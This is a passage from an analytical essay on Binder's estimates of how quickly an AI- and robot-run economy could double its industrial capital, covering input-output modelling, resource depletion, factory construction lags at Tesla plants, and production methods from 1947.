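To replace workers, Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry. For each dollar a firm now pays manual workers per year, it must own ten cents' worth of robots. It must also rent computing from data centres to replace all its workers, manual or not. The table gives the results with full reinvestment, plants running as they do now, and no construction lags. The next section covers those lags.

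| Case | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Robots and computing at expected cost | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Expected cost, with costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 |

The free-labour result can be compared with manufacturing's own ratio of capital to value added once wear is added back. About half of the capital is structures, so average wear is roughly 9% a year. Adding this to 0.61 gives 0.70, or a T of 1.4 years, the same as manufacturing's ratio without intellectual property. Including the rest of the supply chain therefore hardly changes the estimate, probably because service firms, which need little equipment, offset mines and power stations, which need a lot. The value-added ratio for manufacturing as a whole is a good shortcut, but a single factory's sales or unit count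 gives far too short a time.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The eigenvector shows what each industry would produce. Binder's fastest-growing economy has a very different make-up from the present one:

| Sector | Ratio to present share | Share of output at fastest growth | Present share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
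| Electronics | 5.8 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Construction | 4.1 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

Consumer goods and most services almost disappear from such an economy. The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the economy has no use for waiters, teachers or lawyers, so whether AI can replace them doesn't affect the growth rate. Construction workers, machinists and assemblers matter much more.

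These shares use present prices, which would change, so the ratios are only approximate. They still show that the United States could not grow at 0.56 a year as soon as it had robots. That rate assumes an economy whose machinery industry is already large enough, and the US machinery industry is about a sixteenth of the required size relative to the economy. Building it up would take several years.

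### Poorer ore and scarcer fuel

The calculation so far assumes that a tonne of copper or a barrel of oil always takes the same amount of equipment to extract, but mining companies tend to use the best deposits first. When the metal content of ore halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

Copper is the most important case among the common metals. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy ten times as large would be mining ore with 0.15% copper, and that each tonne of copper would then take 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Iron would take only 1.4 times as much, because even poor iron ore is about a third iron. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains, and extracting them takes at least 100 times as much energy. Aluminium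 could replace copper in most electrical uses before ore gets that poor, although aluminium motors are about 30% larger.

None of this slows growth much, because metal mines hold a small share of the economy's capital. Binder tested this in a version of the model where plants are staffed around the clock and growth is 0.79 a year. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much equipment, growth would fall only to 0.75.

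Oil and gas matter much more. If producing them took twice as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.73, and if it took ten times as much, growth would fall to 0.41. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil, leaving around 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned along the way. Multiplying the stock by five would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last longer, since the world has used only 16% of it. Coal would last longer still, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

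The figure of 0.51 a year comes from doubling the equipment that all mining, oil and gas extraction needs. Binder intends the doubling to cover both poorer ore and a switch to renewable power, but it looks too small to cover the switch. When Binder models the switch directly, with plants staffed around the clock and energy technology at its projected 2030 cost, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. Four hours of batteries would not run a factory through the night, so a working solar grid would cost more.

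If electrification had the same proportional effect at present operating hours, it would cut growth from 0.56 a year to between 0.32 and 0.35, a doubling time of about two years. A later essay by Binder also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. So 0.51 a year is a reasonable estimate for the first doubling or two, while oil lasts, but about a third a year is a better estimate for an economy that has given up fossil fuels.

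### Why machine tools can pay back in four weeks

In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates a payback time for each sector. This is how long the sector would take to produce as much of its own product as its expansion requires, including what its suppliers use up. For machine tools it is 0.079 years, or about four weeks, so raising yearly production of machine tools by $1 million takes $79,000 of machine tools.

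These figures assume that plants run day and night and have no offices or other capital that exists only for human workers, so the growth rates in the bottom row differ from those given earlier. In the last column, electricity from solar panels replaces fossil fuels.

| Sector | Payback with present energy (years) | Payback with solar electricity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
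| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Material-handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| *Whole economy's growth rate (per year)* | *1.15* | *0.48* |

With present energy sources, no sector has a payback time longer than six weeks, yet the whole economy takes seven months to double. The two-plant example shows how both can be true. Its payback times are the diagonal entries of its table, two years for machines and one year for steel. Each counts only one product, so the two years cover the machines that the workshop needs but not its building, and the one year covers the steel that the steelworks needs but not the rest of its machines. They add up to three years, which is T for the two plants as a whole.

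These payback times add up exactly because both plants hold machines and structures in the same proportions. The proportions differ between real industries, so the sum is only a rough guide for them. With present energy, the seven payback times in the table add up to 0.45 years, about half of the 0.87 years that a growth rate of 1.15 implies. Hundreds of smaller sectors account for the rest.

A payback time also depends on how finely the tables divide the economy. If half the workshop's machines were lathes and half were presses, and the tables listed them separately, each would have a payback time of one year instead of two. The whole workshop would still take three years. The four-week payback for machine tools is therefore short mostly because they are a small part of industry's capital.

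Payback times are more useful as limits. Even if everything else were free, the economy could not grow faster than one divided by its longest payback time. For machine tools that limit is 12.6 a year, which is too high to matter. For solar electricity it is 0.64 a year, not far above the whole economy's growth rate of 0.48. Replacing fossil fuels would make power by far the largest obstacle to growth, because each solar panel takes over a year and a half to generate the electricity that goes into expanding the supply. With present energy sources, growth is 1.15 a year, and making energy free would raise it only to about 1.5, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

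The solar result is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. In the first part of the series, an economy with offices that ran entirely on solar power without batteries grew at 0.61 a year at 2023 costs. The fourth part removes the offices, which should raise growth, but gets 0.48. How much solar power slows growth evidently depends a great deal on how one models it.

The machine-tool figure is also probably too short. In 1941, tool builders needed about four months to make as many tools as they used, even though they were running extra shifts. Part of the difference may come from the capital data, which assign tool builders the average equipment of all machinery makers, including those that make air conditioners. A lathe maker almost certainly owns more lathes per dollar of sales than the average machinery maker.

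### Can dollars stand in for physical quantities?

A change in prices would not change T. If the price of steel doubled, a dollar of machines would contain 75 cents of steel instead of 37.5, but a dollar of yearly steel output would need only 80 cents of machines instead of $1.60. The two changes cancel, and T is still three years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the general rule that a table in dollars is a table of physical quantities in different units, so the level of prices does not affect the growth rate. This is an advantage over the simple ratio of capital to value added, which would shift if automation made buildings cheaper relative to machines.

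The rule holds only if each sector sells one product at one price. Aluminium smelters usually pay less for a kilowatt-hour than offices do, so a dollar buys a smelter more electricity. The machinery sector sells both lathes and air conditioners, and an economy that needed sixteen times as much machinery would need a different mix of the two than today's. Binder thinks the detailed tables divide sectors finely enough to track physical quantities closely.

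One way to test this is to use fewer, broader sectors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation in its second part with 71 sectors instead of 398, and gets 0.57 a year with free labour, compared with 0.61. With robots and computing included, it gets 0.53, compared with 0.56. Averaging what industries buy from one another evidently makes little difference to the result. But the test does not show whether averaging what they own matters, because the capital data come from about 70 groups in both versions.

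### How good are the capital data?

Chip plants are among the most expensive factories, but they get the same ratio of capital to sales as the rest of electronics. Electronics would make up 6.4% of output at fastest growth, so if it is assigned an average amount of capital per dollar of sales but really needs twice as much, growth would fall only from 0.56 to about 0.52. A few sectors, including the postal service, have no capital at all in the data, which makes the growth estimate very slightly too high.

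A larger problem is that Binder uses the BEA's net values, which understate the cost of a second set of equipment. For manufacturers, valuing everything as if it were new raised T from 1.4 years to about 2.0. If the same correction applied to the whole economy, capital would be about 40% larger and yearly retirements would fall to about 2%. Growth with free labour would then be about 0.47 a year instead of 0.61, and the doubling time would be 1.5 years instead of 1.1. This rough correction changes the result more than Binder's estimate for the cost of robots and computing does.

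*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data on 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the average growth rate is 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. Germany is slowest at 0.39 and France is fastest at 0.68. The United States is exactly average, which suggests that its statistics are not unusual.

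Binder leaves out Ireland (1.14) because multinational companies book profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes Irish factories look far more productive than they are. Binder also leaves out Britain (0.92) because its figure appears to reflect a fault in the capital data. Including both would raise the average only to 0.60. Binder expects more detailed tables to raise the other countries' results by about a tenth, as they do for the United States.

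This makes it unlikely that an error specific to the BEA explains the result. It can't rule out errors that all the countries share, and the OECD capital figures are also net values. The comparison also leaves out China and all poor countries. Binder suspects that developing countries use more labour and less capital, which would make their maximum growth rates higher, but could not find tables detailed enough to check.

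### Imports

The model has no foreign trade. When an American factory buys a Japanese machine tool, the tables record a purchase of machine tools, and the calculation treats it as if an American tool builder had made it by American methods. The result is the growth rate of a self-sufficient economy that uses American methods to make everything, including the goods the US now imports.

This simplification is reasonable for the world as a whole, since the world can't import anything. The true rate is higher if foreign suppliers use less capital per dollar than American ones, and lower if they use more. The OECD results suggest the difference is not enormous, because countries that import very different things have broadly similar rates.

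The assumption is much more generous for a single country. The United States buys some chips and chip-making machines that no American company makes, and the tables give only an average recipe for the sector those goods belong to. A country that grew at 0.56 a year while its foreign suppliers grew at 3% would soon have to learn to make those goods itself, and the calculation leaves out the time and cost of learning.

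### A robot industry made from other industries

No statistical agency publishes data on the inputs needed to make general-purpose robots, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* approximates them with a mix of four existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. It assumes that a robot factory needs the same capital per dollar of output as a car factory. This method can't show shortages of particular parts, such as the precision gearboxes that now limit humanoid production. Otherwise, the exact mix makes little difference, because the four industries have fairly similar needs and robots make up only 1.4% of output.

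The cost of robots per worker replaced matters much more. The figure of ten cents of robots per dollar of wages assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces four people at $70,000 a year each. That assumption does not fit the growth rate of 0.56, which is for factories running their present hours, too few to keep a robot working around the clock. If each robot replaced only one person, firms would need four times as many robots. Judging by the difference between Binder's expected and tenfold costs, growth would then be about 0.45 a year, a doubling time of a year and a half.

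A $100,000 robot that worked human hours would cost about thirteen times as much per worker as Binder assumes. The robot cost in the case with tenfold costs and a growth rate of 0.33 is therefore not especially pessimistic, although that case also makes computing ten times as expensive. Cheap robots and long working hours are both plausible in an automated economy, but longer hours would also raise the output of every other machine.

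## How long new factories take to build and start

Binder's growth rate of 0.56 a year assumes that new factories start producing as soon as their materials exist. In practice, a new factory goes through several stages, which often overlap:

- planning and permits;
- construction of the building;
- delivery of the equipment, which takes weeks for standard machines and over a year for some specialised ones;
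- installation;
- commissioning, when engineers test the machines and adjust them until they work together;
- the climb to full output.

Published construction times often cover different stages, so one factory can appear to have taken six months or a year.

### Tesla's Shanghai car plant

*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai plant as an example of best current practice and says it was built in 168 days. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months from groundbreaking until the plant was ready for production.

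The 168 days are the time Tesla's Shanghai factory took to get a power connection. *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (Monika, 2019) cites a Xinhua report that 168 *working* days passed between Tesla's application for a power supply and 17 October 2019, when a substation began delivering electricity. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) describes this period correctly in its text, but its subheading wrongly says that Tesla went from permits to a finished plant in that time. Manufacturing Magazine (2021) repeated the mistake.

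The date 168 working days before 17 October falls between February and April, depending on the length of the working week. Construction had already begun on 7 January, according to *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization).

Tesla announced on 23 October, nine and a half months after groundbreaking, that it was making complete cars on a trial basis, but it did not say when the trials had started. Eight months could therefore be right for the first trial cars, which would put them in early September. Tesla's rounded figure for the whole plant is ten months.

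Tesla saved time by overlapping the stages. *Tesla to Open Shanghai Gigafactory by Year End, City Official Says* (Tang, 2019) reported that in early July the building was almost complete and workers were already installing equipment. However, according to Bloomberg, the first power line carried only enough electricity for preliminary production, and the plant would need eight times as much to run at capacity.

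By 3 January 2020, almost a year after groundbreaking, the plant had made just under 1,000 saleable cars. Tesla (2020) also reported having demonstrated that the plant could make more than 3,000 cars a week, not counting battery packs, which it had only just begun to produce. Later that year, output passed 5,000 cars a week (Tesla, 2021).

### Faster and slower cases

Tesla's second Shanghai factory makes Megapacks, large batteries for power grids. When Tesla announced the factory in April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that construction would begin that summer and production in the second quarter of 2024. The factory did not get its construction permit until May 2024, although Tesla had been using a streamlined approvals service since December 2023, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024).

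Construction then took seven months, from 23 May to 26 December. The first Megapack came off the line on 11 February 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla expands into China's grid market* (2025). The project took 13 months to break ground and less than nine more to make its first product.

Waiting for a permit ties up hardly any materials, so it doesn't count as a construction lag in the growth equations. If owners apply early enough, permits delay only the first round of new factories.

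Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory in China takes six to nine months at best and usually 10 to 12. They estimate two years or more in most Western countries. Both of Tesla's Shanghai plants took at least eight months to make a first product, so six months looks optimistic for a large plant in China.

Tesla's plant near Berlin was slower to start than its plant in Shanghai. Tesla announced the Berlin plant in November 2019, and its *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) forecast the first deliveries for 2021. Tesla was still building the plant in April 2021, 17 months after the announcement, according to Manufacturing Magazine. In Shanghai, it was making trial cars 15 months after signing the agreement for the plant.

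Tesla hopes to be faster in Texas, where it is building a factory for its Optimus humanoid robots. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou 2026) reports that construction began in late March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up by September. Digital Today reports that production is expected to start around summer 2027, about 15 months after construction began.

### Retooling an existing plant

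Converting an existing car plant avoids most of the construction. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in the United States takes six to ten months. Their example is Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles.

Tesla is converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line on 9 May 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Workers took 46 days to remove the old assembly lines, according to Auto24's *Tesla разобрала свой автозавод во Фремонте* (2026).

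Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, planned to start production of the Optimus robot in late July or August. He warned that early output would be "quite slow" because the robot has 10,000 unique parts and the production line is entirely new (Electrek, *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year*, 2026). Production had started by 21 October, but Tesla called it an "early ramp" and set no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reported that customers might receive robots in 2027.

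So the conversion took at most five and a half months to reach a first product, slightly below Denain and Rivière's range, but the factory is not yet close to full output. Fremont also had to stop making two car models. Retooling can help an economy switch quickly from consumer goods to machinery, but it adds no factory buildings, so an economy that keeps doubling must also build new plants.

### From construction time to effective lag

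If builders commit materials evenly during construction, the effective lag is about half the construction time, because the first materials sit idle for the whole period while the last machines to arrive are idle only briefly. Commissioning adds its full length to the lag, because everything in the factory is already in place. A slow climb to full output adds a delay equal to the lost production divided by the production rate at full capacity.

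Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory took about seven months to build and made its first Megapack a month and a half later. It made its 1,000th on 29 July 2025, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory hits 1,000th Megapack milestone*. At its planned capacity of 10,000 a year, it would have made about 4,600 by then, so the slow start lost the equivalent of 4.3 months of full production. Adding this to half the construction time, about 3.6 months, and the month and a half before the first Megapack gives an effective lag of more than nine months, which is longer than the construction itself.

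The same method gives about seven months for the Shanghai car plant. Half the time from groundbreaking to the announcement of trial cars is 4.7 months, and the plant then lost nearly all of its production over the next 2.4 months. This estimate excludes any production lost during 2020.

A shortage of orders or parts may explain some of the lost output. Factories that copied an existing design exactly might also start faster, although Tesla already had experience making Megapacks in the United States. Still, half the construction time is better treated as a minimum for the effective lag than as an estimate of it.

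### How lags change the growth rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses one lag for buildings and other structures, which make up about half of all capital, and another for equipment. It then solves the lag equation for the whole economy. The table shows yearly growth rates, assuming plants are staffed around the clock and robots and computing are at their expected cost.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
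|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A six-month lag on structures lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year, and a two-year lag lengthens it to 17 months. These are effective lags, which equal half the construction time if spending is even and the factory starts immediately at full output. A Western factory that takes two years to build therefore belongs in the one-year column, or further right if it starts slowly.

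Delays to equipment slow growth at least as much as delays to buildings. A six-month lag on equipment alone cuts growth to 0.64, compared with 0.68 for the same lag on buildings, so faster construction would not help much if the machines arrived late.

Binder's main estimate assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. At present operating hours, and with the allowance for costlier mining and energy, these lags cut growth from 0.51 to 0.45 a year, so industry would double in about a year and a half. Binder's mistake about the 168 days hardly changes this result, because six months is a cautious assumption if a good factory takes only six months to build.

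But one month looks too short for equipment in new factories. Workers were installing machines in Shanghai by early July 2019, and by January 2020 the plant had made fewer than 1,000 cars for sale. If all capital instead takes as long to become productive as it did in these factories, Binder's model reduces to the simple lag equation, with the growth rate without lags in place of 1/T. The table sets this rate at 0.56 a year, which assumes present operating hours and no rise in mining costs. The last row combines two years of construction with the Megapack factory's slow start.

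| Case | Effective lag | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 0 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Shanghai car plant | 7 months | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| Shanghai Megapack plant | 9 months | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| Two-year construction, slow start | 18 months | 0.34 | 2.1 |

This is somewhat pessimistic, because trucks and replacement machines can start work without waiting for a new factory. But it suggests that today's construction and start-up times add roughly five to ten months to the doubling time.

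### If a mine takes three years

A reader of Forethought's note objected that mines take far too long to open for industry to double every year. A typical mine needs more than ten years of exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction and start-up.

Davidson asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if robots did it day and night. But Davidson argued that industry could double every year even if every mine took three years to build. It would have to build enough mines in each three-year cycle to end with eight times as many as it started with.

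Davidson is right that a three-year wait does not cap steady growth at one doubling every three years. It does require a lot of idle capital. If each mine needed all its materials at the start, there would be seven unfinished mines for every working one. With even spending, construction time L multiplies the capital an industry needs by

(e^(gL) − 1)/(gL)

If mines take three years to build and the economy doubles every year, the total capital in mines would be 3.4 times the capital in working mines, so unfinished mines would hold 2.4 times as much capital as working ones.

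Needing more capital for metal mines would slow growth only slightly, because they are a small part of an economy's capital. Binder's tests imply that if all metal mines needed five times as much capital, growth with round-the-clock staffing would fall from 0.79 a year to about 0.74. If oil, gas and all other mining also needed five times as much, growth would fall to 0.50. Davidson's reply is therefore much stronger for copper than for oil.

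The reader also asked who would finance the mines if interest rates rose sharply. Davidson agreed that higher rates would add to the cost. But in an economy growing this fast, a high interest rate mostly reflects what the idle capital could have produced elsewhere, so adding it to the 3.4 would count the same cost twice.

Predicting growth is a harder problem. Mining companies would have to start mines for an economy eight times as large as the current one. If the economy then grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, it would be only 3.4 times as large when the mines opened, and more than half of the mining capacity would be unnecessary. If the companies planned for slow growth and the economy grew fast, metal shortages would hold back other industries.

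At the start of a boom, nobody would yet have begun building the extra mines. For about three years, industry would have to run existing mines for longer hours, recycle more scrap, or take metal from consumer goods. Mines that take three years to build could therefore delay rapid growth but would not prevent it.

Davidson's reply also doesn't address the decade of exploration. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so at first it would have to rely on known deposits. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of which is still in use, and known deposits contain another 2.1 billion. That is enough for a capital stock about 3.6 times as large as today's, or nearly two doublings. After that, industry would have to explore much faster or replace copper with aluminium.

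### Delays that more labour cannot remove

More workers or robots can shorten many stages by working at night, preparing parts off site and building several sections at once, but they can't speed up chemical reactions or heat flow in the same way. Concrete, for example, hardens as cement reacts with water, and precast parts need about two weeks to cure. The heat-resistant lining of a new furnace also has to cure before the furnace can run, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts.

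Chip plants take a long time to raise the share of chips that work, because engineers need results from finished chips and an advanced chip spends about 90 days in production. Extra staff can test more changes at once, but each round still takes months. Biological processes are also hard to speed up. Cells used to make drugs, for example, take 30 to 60 days to grow.

Long delivery times are often due to queues, as they were for machine tools in the early 1950s. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers may wait years for one. More transformer factories would shorten the queue but not the time it takes to make each transformer.

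Binder later gave each sector its own lag, keeping these physical limits but assuming that permits took no time and that construction matched the fastest demonstrated speeds. Even with such fast construction, and with plants staffed around the clock, the lags reduced growth from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, or by about a seventh.

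## Running and designing plants for robots

Most factories stand idle for part of the week because their workers go home. Robots could keep the same machines running, and plants built only for robots would need no offices, parking spaces or driver's cabs. Binder estimates that with changes like these, industry could double every four to eight months. The estimate is based partly on old production statistics and surveys of working plants, but it also depends on equipment that nobody has built.

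### Longer hours

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the US Census Bureau's Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity to estimate the effect of longer hours. The survey compares what manufacturers produce with two benchmarks for what they could produce. Full production means no machine stands idle during a plant's existing shifts. Emergency production means staffing every plant around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

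The survey also records how many hours a week plants run. Binder uses this to calculate a theoretical maximum, in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The survey covers only manufacturers, so Binder uses other official figures for mines, power companies and builders.

Longer hours reduce the equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, but not the materials, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours a day the mill runs. The table shows the growth rates that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for each level. The last two columns account for robots, computing, costlier mining and energy, and construction lags.

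| Operating level | Growth with free labour (per year) | Growth with all costs and lags (per year) | Doubling time with all costs and lags (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current operation | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 0.95 | 0.7 |

For the whole economy, the gain from never closing is much smaller than the fourfold gain possible for a workshop open 40 hours a week. If about 9% of capital wears out each year, a growth rate of 1.38 implies that equipment produces 2.1 times as much as it does now. The gain is smaller partly because many of the most important plants already run day and night, as a reader of Forethought's note pointed out about metal and chemical plants.

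By the same calculation, emergency staffing raises output by only about a third. That estimate looks cautious for metalworking, where American output per machine tool more than doubled during the Second World War, although idle tools and better designs explain part of that rise. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the emergency level and the theoretical maximum, because robots could change tools and maintain machines faster than people. The maximum is calculated rather than based on what plants reported they could do.

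Running machines for longer may also wear them out faster. The BEA's depreciation rates are based on the age at which firms retire equipment, and Binder keeps them the same however long the plants run. If the forty-machine workshop doubled its hours, T would fall from two years to one. With 10% of its machines failing each year, its growth rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 a year. If doubling the hours also doubled the failures, the growth rate would rise only to 0.8.

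In Binder's model, making all wear proportional to output lowers growth with free labour from 0.85 to about 0.83 a year at the emergency level, and from 1.38 to 1.29 at the maximum. The true effect is probably smaller because, although moving parts wear with use, buildings and pipelines mostly weather and corrode at the same rate whether or not the plant runs.

### Plants without people

The third part of Binder's series starts from plants staffed around the clock, with robots, computing and very fast construction. Together these give a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling time of about a year. Binder then removes whatever firms own or buy only because people work for them.

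Binder removes offices, payroll systems and the lunches mining companies buy for their miners. Factory buildings, trucks and mobile machines remain, but Binder cuts their cost by 10% because they would no longer need bathrooms, locker rooms, parking or driver's cabs. Legal, accounting and consulting services are harder to divide into needed and unneeded parts, because a firm run by AI would have no employment disputes but would still have to audit its accounts and decide what to build. Binder calls the split a crude estimate.

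These cuts raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 12 months to 9.5. The largest savings come from office and commercial buildings, both owned and rented. Without construction lags, growth would rise more, from 0.79 to 1.15 a year.

Binder is more confident in this change than in the others, since an office has no purpose without office workers. National accounts also record how much office space each industry owns. But the full gain requires plants with no people, because a site with even a few human technicians would still need some of what they use.

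### Bringing average plants closer to the best

In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, the share that Bloom and colleagues (2019) link to management, research, computing and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors, which better management would not change.

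Closing a third of the gap with the best plants would raise productivity by about 12% in an average manufacturing industry, and Binder assumes 10% elsewhere. Half of this gain only saves labour, which hardly matters once robots are cheap. The other half lets a plant make the same goods with about 6% less of everything, including equipment, which raises growth modestly. This even split is uncertain because no study has directly measured whether the best plants save mainly labour or mainly equipment.

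Forethought uses similar evidence to reach a much larger figure. It cites studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, and concludes that AI could make organisations about three times as productive. This gain is one reason it expects AI management to cut doubling times by a factor of two to four.

Forethought's estimate is larger because it assumes firms close the whole gap, and measures that gap against a rarer kind of firm. It also doesn't separate savings of labour from savings of equipment. A firm that needs half as many workers but the same machines has the same T, so Binder's smaller figure is the better guide to how fast equipment could reproduce itself.

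### Equipment that wears out sooner

Durable equipment makes sense when growth is slow. Suppose a building costs $1 million and the interest rate is 5%. Making it 10% cheaper would save $5,000 a year in interest. If the owner has already chosen the most economical design, the cheaper version must offset that saving with about $5,000 a year in extra wear.

In an economy growing at 80% a year, the same $100,000 could produce about $80,000 a year elsewhere, so an extra $5,000 for wear would be well worth paying. Durability would also lose most of its value. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would produce nearly all of its output when it was a negligible part of industry.

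Taken literally, this reasoning leads to equipment too flimsy to work. Foundations still have to bear loads, cables have to carry current, and furnace linings have to survive heat. Binder therefore set a limit for each type of equipment, using estimates by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. With those limits, this change alone would raise growth from 0.68 to slightly less than 0.85 a year. About half of the gain comes from buildings, and much of the rest from vehicles and machinery.

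No measurements of short-lived equipment support the limits, because firms have had little reason to build such equipment. Binder is not sure the limits are achievable, but thinks making everything just 10% cheaper is probably too cautious.

### More labour for each machine

Cheap labour would also change how much equipment firms want. In Binder's model, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. A firm could then use simpler machines, with more robots to load, adjust and unload them.

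Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how far firms shift between labour and capital when their relative price changes. If it is zero, every machine needs a fixed number of workers, however cheap labour is. Using estimates from American plants, Binder finds that half of all industries would cut their ordinary equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half would more than double the robots and computers that replace their workers.

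Those estimates come from small changes in wages, but the model makes labour about 92% cheaper. Binder warns against taking the results too seriously. Combined with better management, shorter-lived equipment and removing offices, this change raises growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about six months.

### Why methods from 1947 could be faster

Old production statistics are a more direct test because they cover plants that used more labour and less equipment. American input-output tables go back to 1947. If labour were free, the production methods of 1947 would have allowed growth more than twice as fast as the methods of 2017.

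Since then, manufacturers have replaced workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the amount of equipment per unit of output, which T depends on. Suppose two plants each add $1 million of value a year. The older design uses $700,000 of equipment and ten workers, and the newer one uses $1.5 million and three. At $70,000 per worker, the newer plant saves $490,000 a year in wages, which pays for its extra equipment in 20 months. But if labour were free, the older plant would have a T of 0.7 years and the newer one 1.5.

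The older plant's advantage depends on cheap robots. If a $30,000 robot replaced each worker, T would be 1.0 years for the older plant and 1.6 years for the newer one. With $100,000 robots, the figures would be 1.7 and 1.8, so the older design would hardly be worth reviving.

Because the economy of 1947 had no robots or AI chips, Binder combines it with later ones, treating the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands that trade with one another. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. The islands exchange goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each supplies its own construction and business services. An aluminium smelter from 1972 therefore comes with the building methods and law firms of 1972. A computer program then finds the combination of old and new methods that makes the economy grow fastest.

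Of the 398 goods and services in the 2017 tables, Binder considers 97 similar enough to compare with at least one earlier year. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. With only those goods traded and no offices, growth is 1.12 a year. Growth is higher, but less certain, when the trade also includes goods that have changed somewhat and goods that Binder can compare only by inflation-adjusted sales. When all 97 are traded, heavy industrial goods come mainly from the oldest tables, and most machinery comes from the 1987 tables.

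The table shows how the changes add up. All rows assume emergency staffing, robots at their expected cost, and construction at the fastest demonstrated speeds.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 |
| 2017 methods, no offices or services for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 |
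| Old and new methods for the most comparable goods, no offices | 1.12 | 7.5 |
| Old and new methods for all 97 goods, no offices, better management, shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

The last row leaves out the calculation with the elasticity of substitution, because the old methods already include more labour per machine.

Real plants once ran with these older ratios of equipment to output, so the ratios are better evidence than an elasticity extrapolated far beyond the wage changes used to estimate it. The 1947 figures are still rough. Binder applies the 2017 adjustment for longer hours to every year, which overstates growth if plants ran for more of the week in 1947 than in 2017. The capital data also seem to leave out the equipment in any factories that the government had built during the war and still owned, although the output of those factories would be counted.

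Binder's central estimate for all these changes is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. Binder describes the changes as a grab bag, each with its own uncertainties, and doubts that existing or past methods could go much faster. The estimated growth rate could still be too low, because it doesn't include running plants nearly every hour of the week or making machines smaller.

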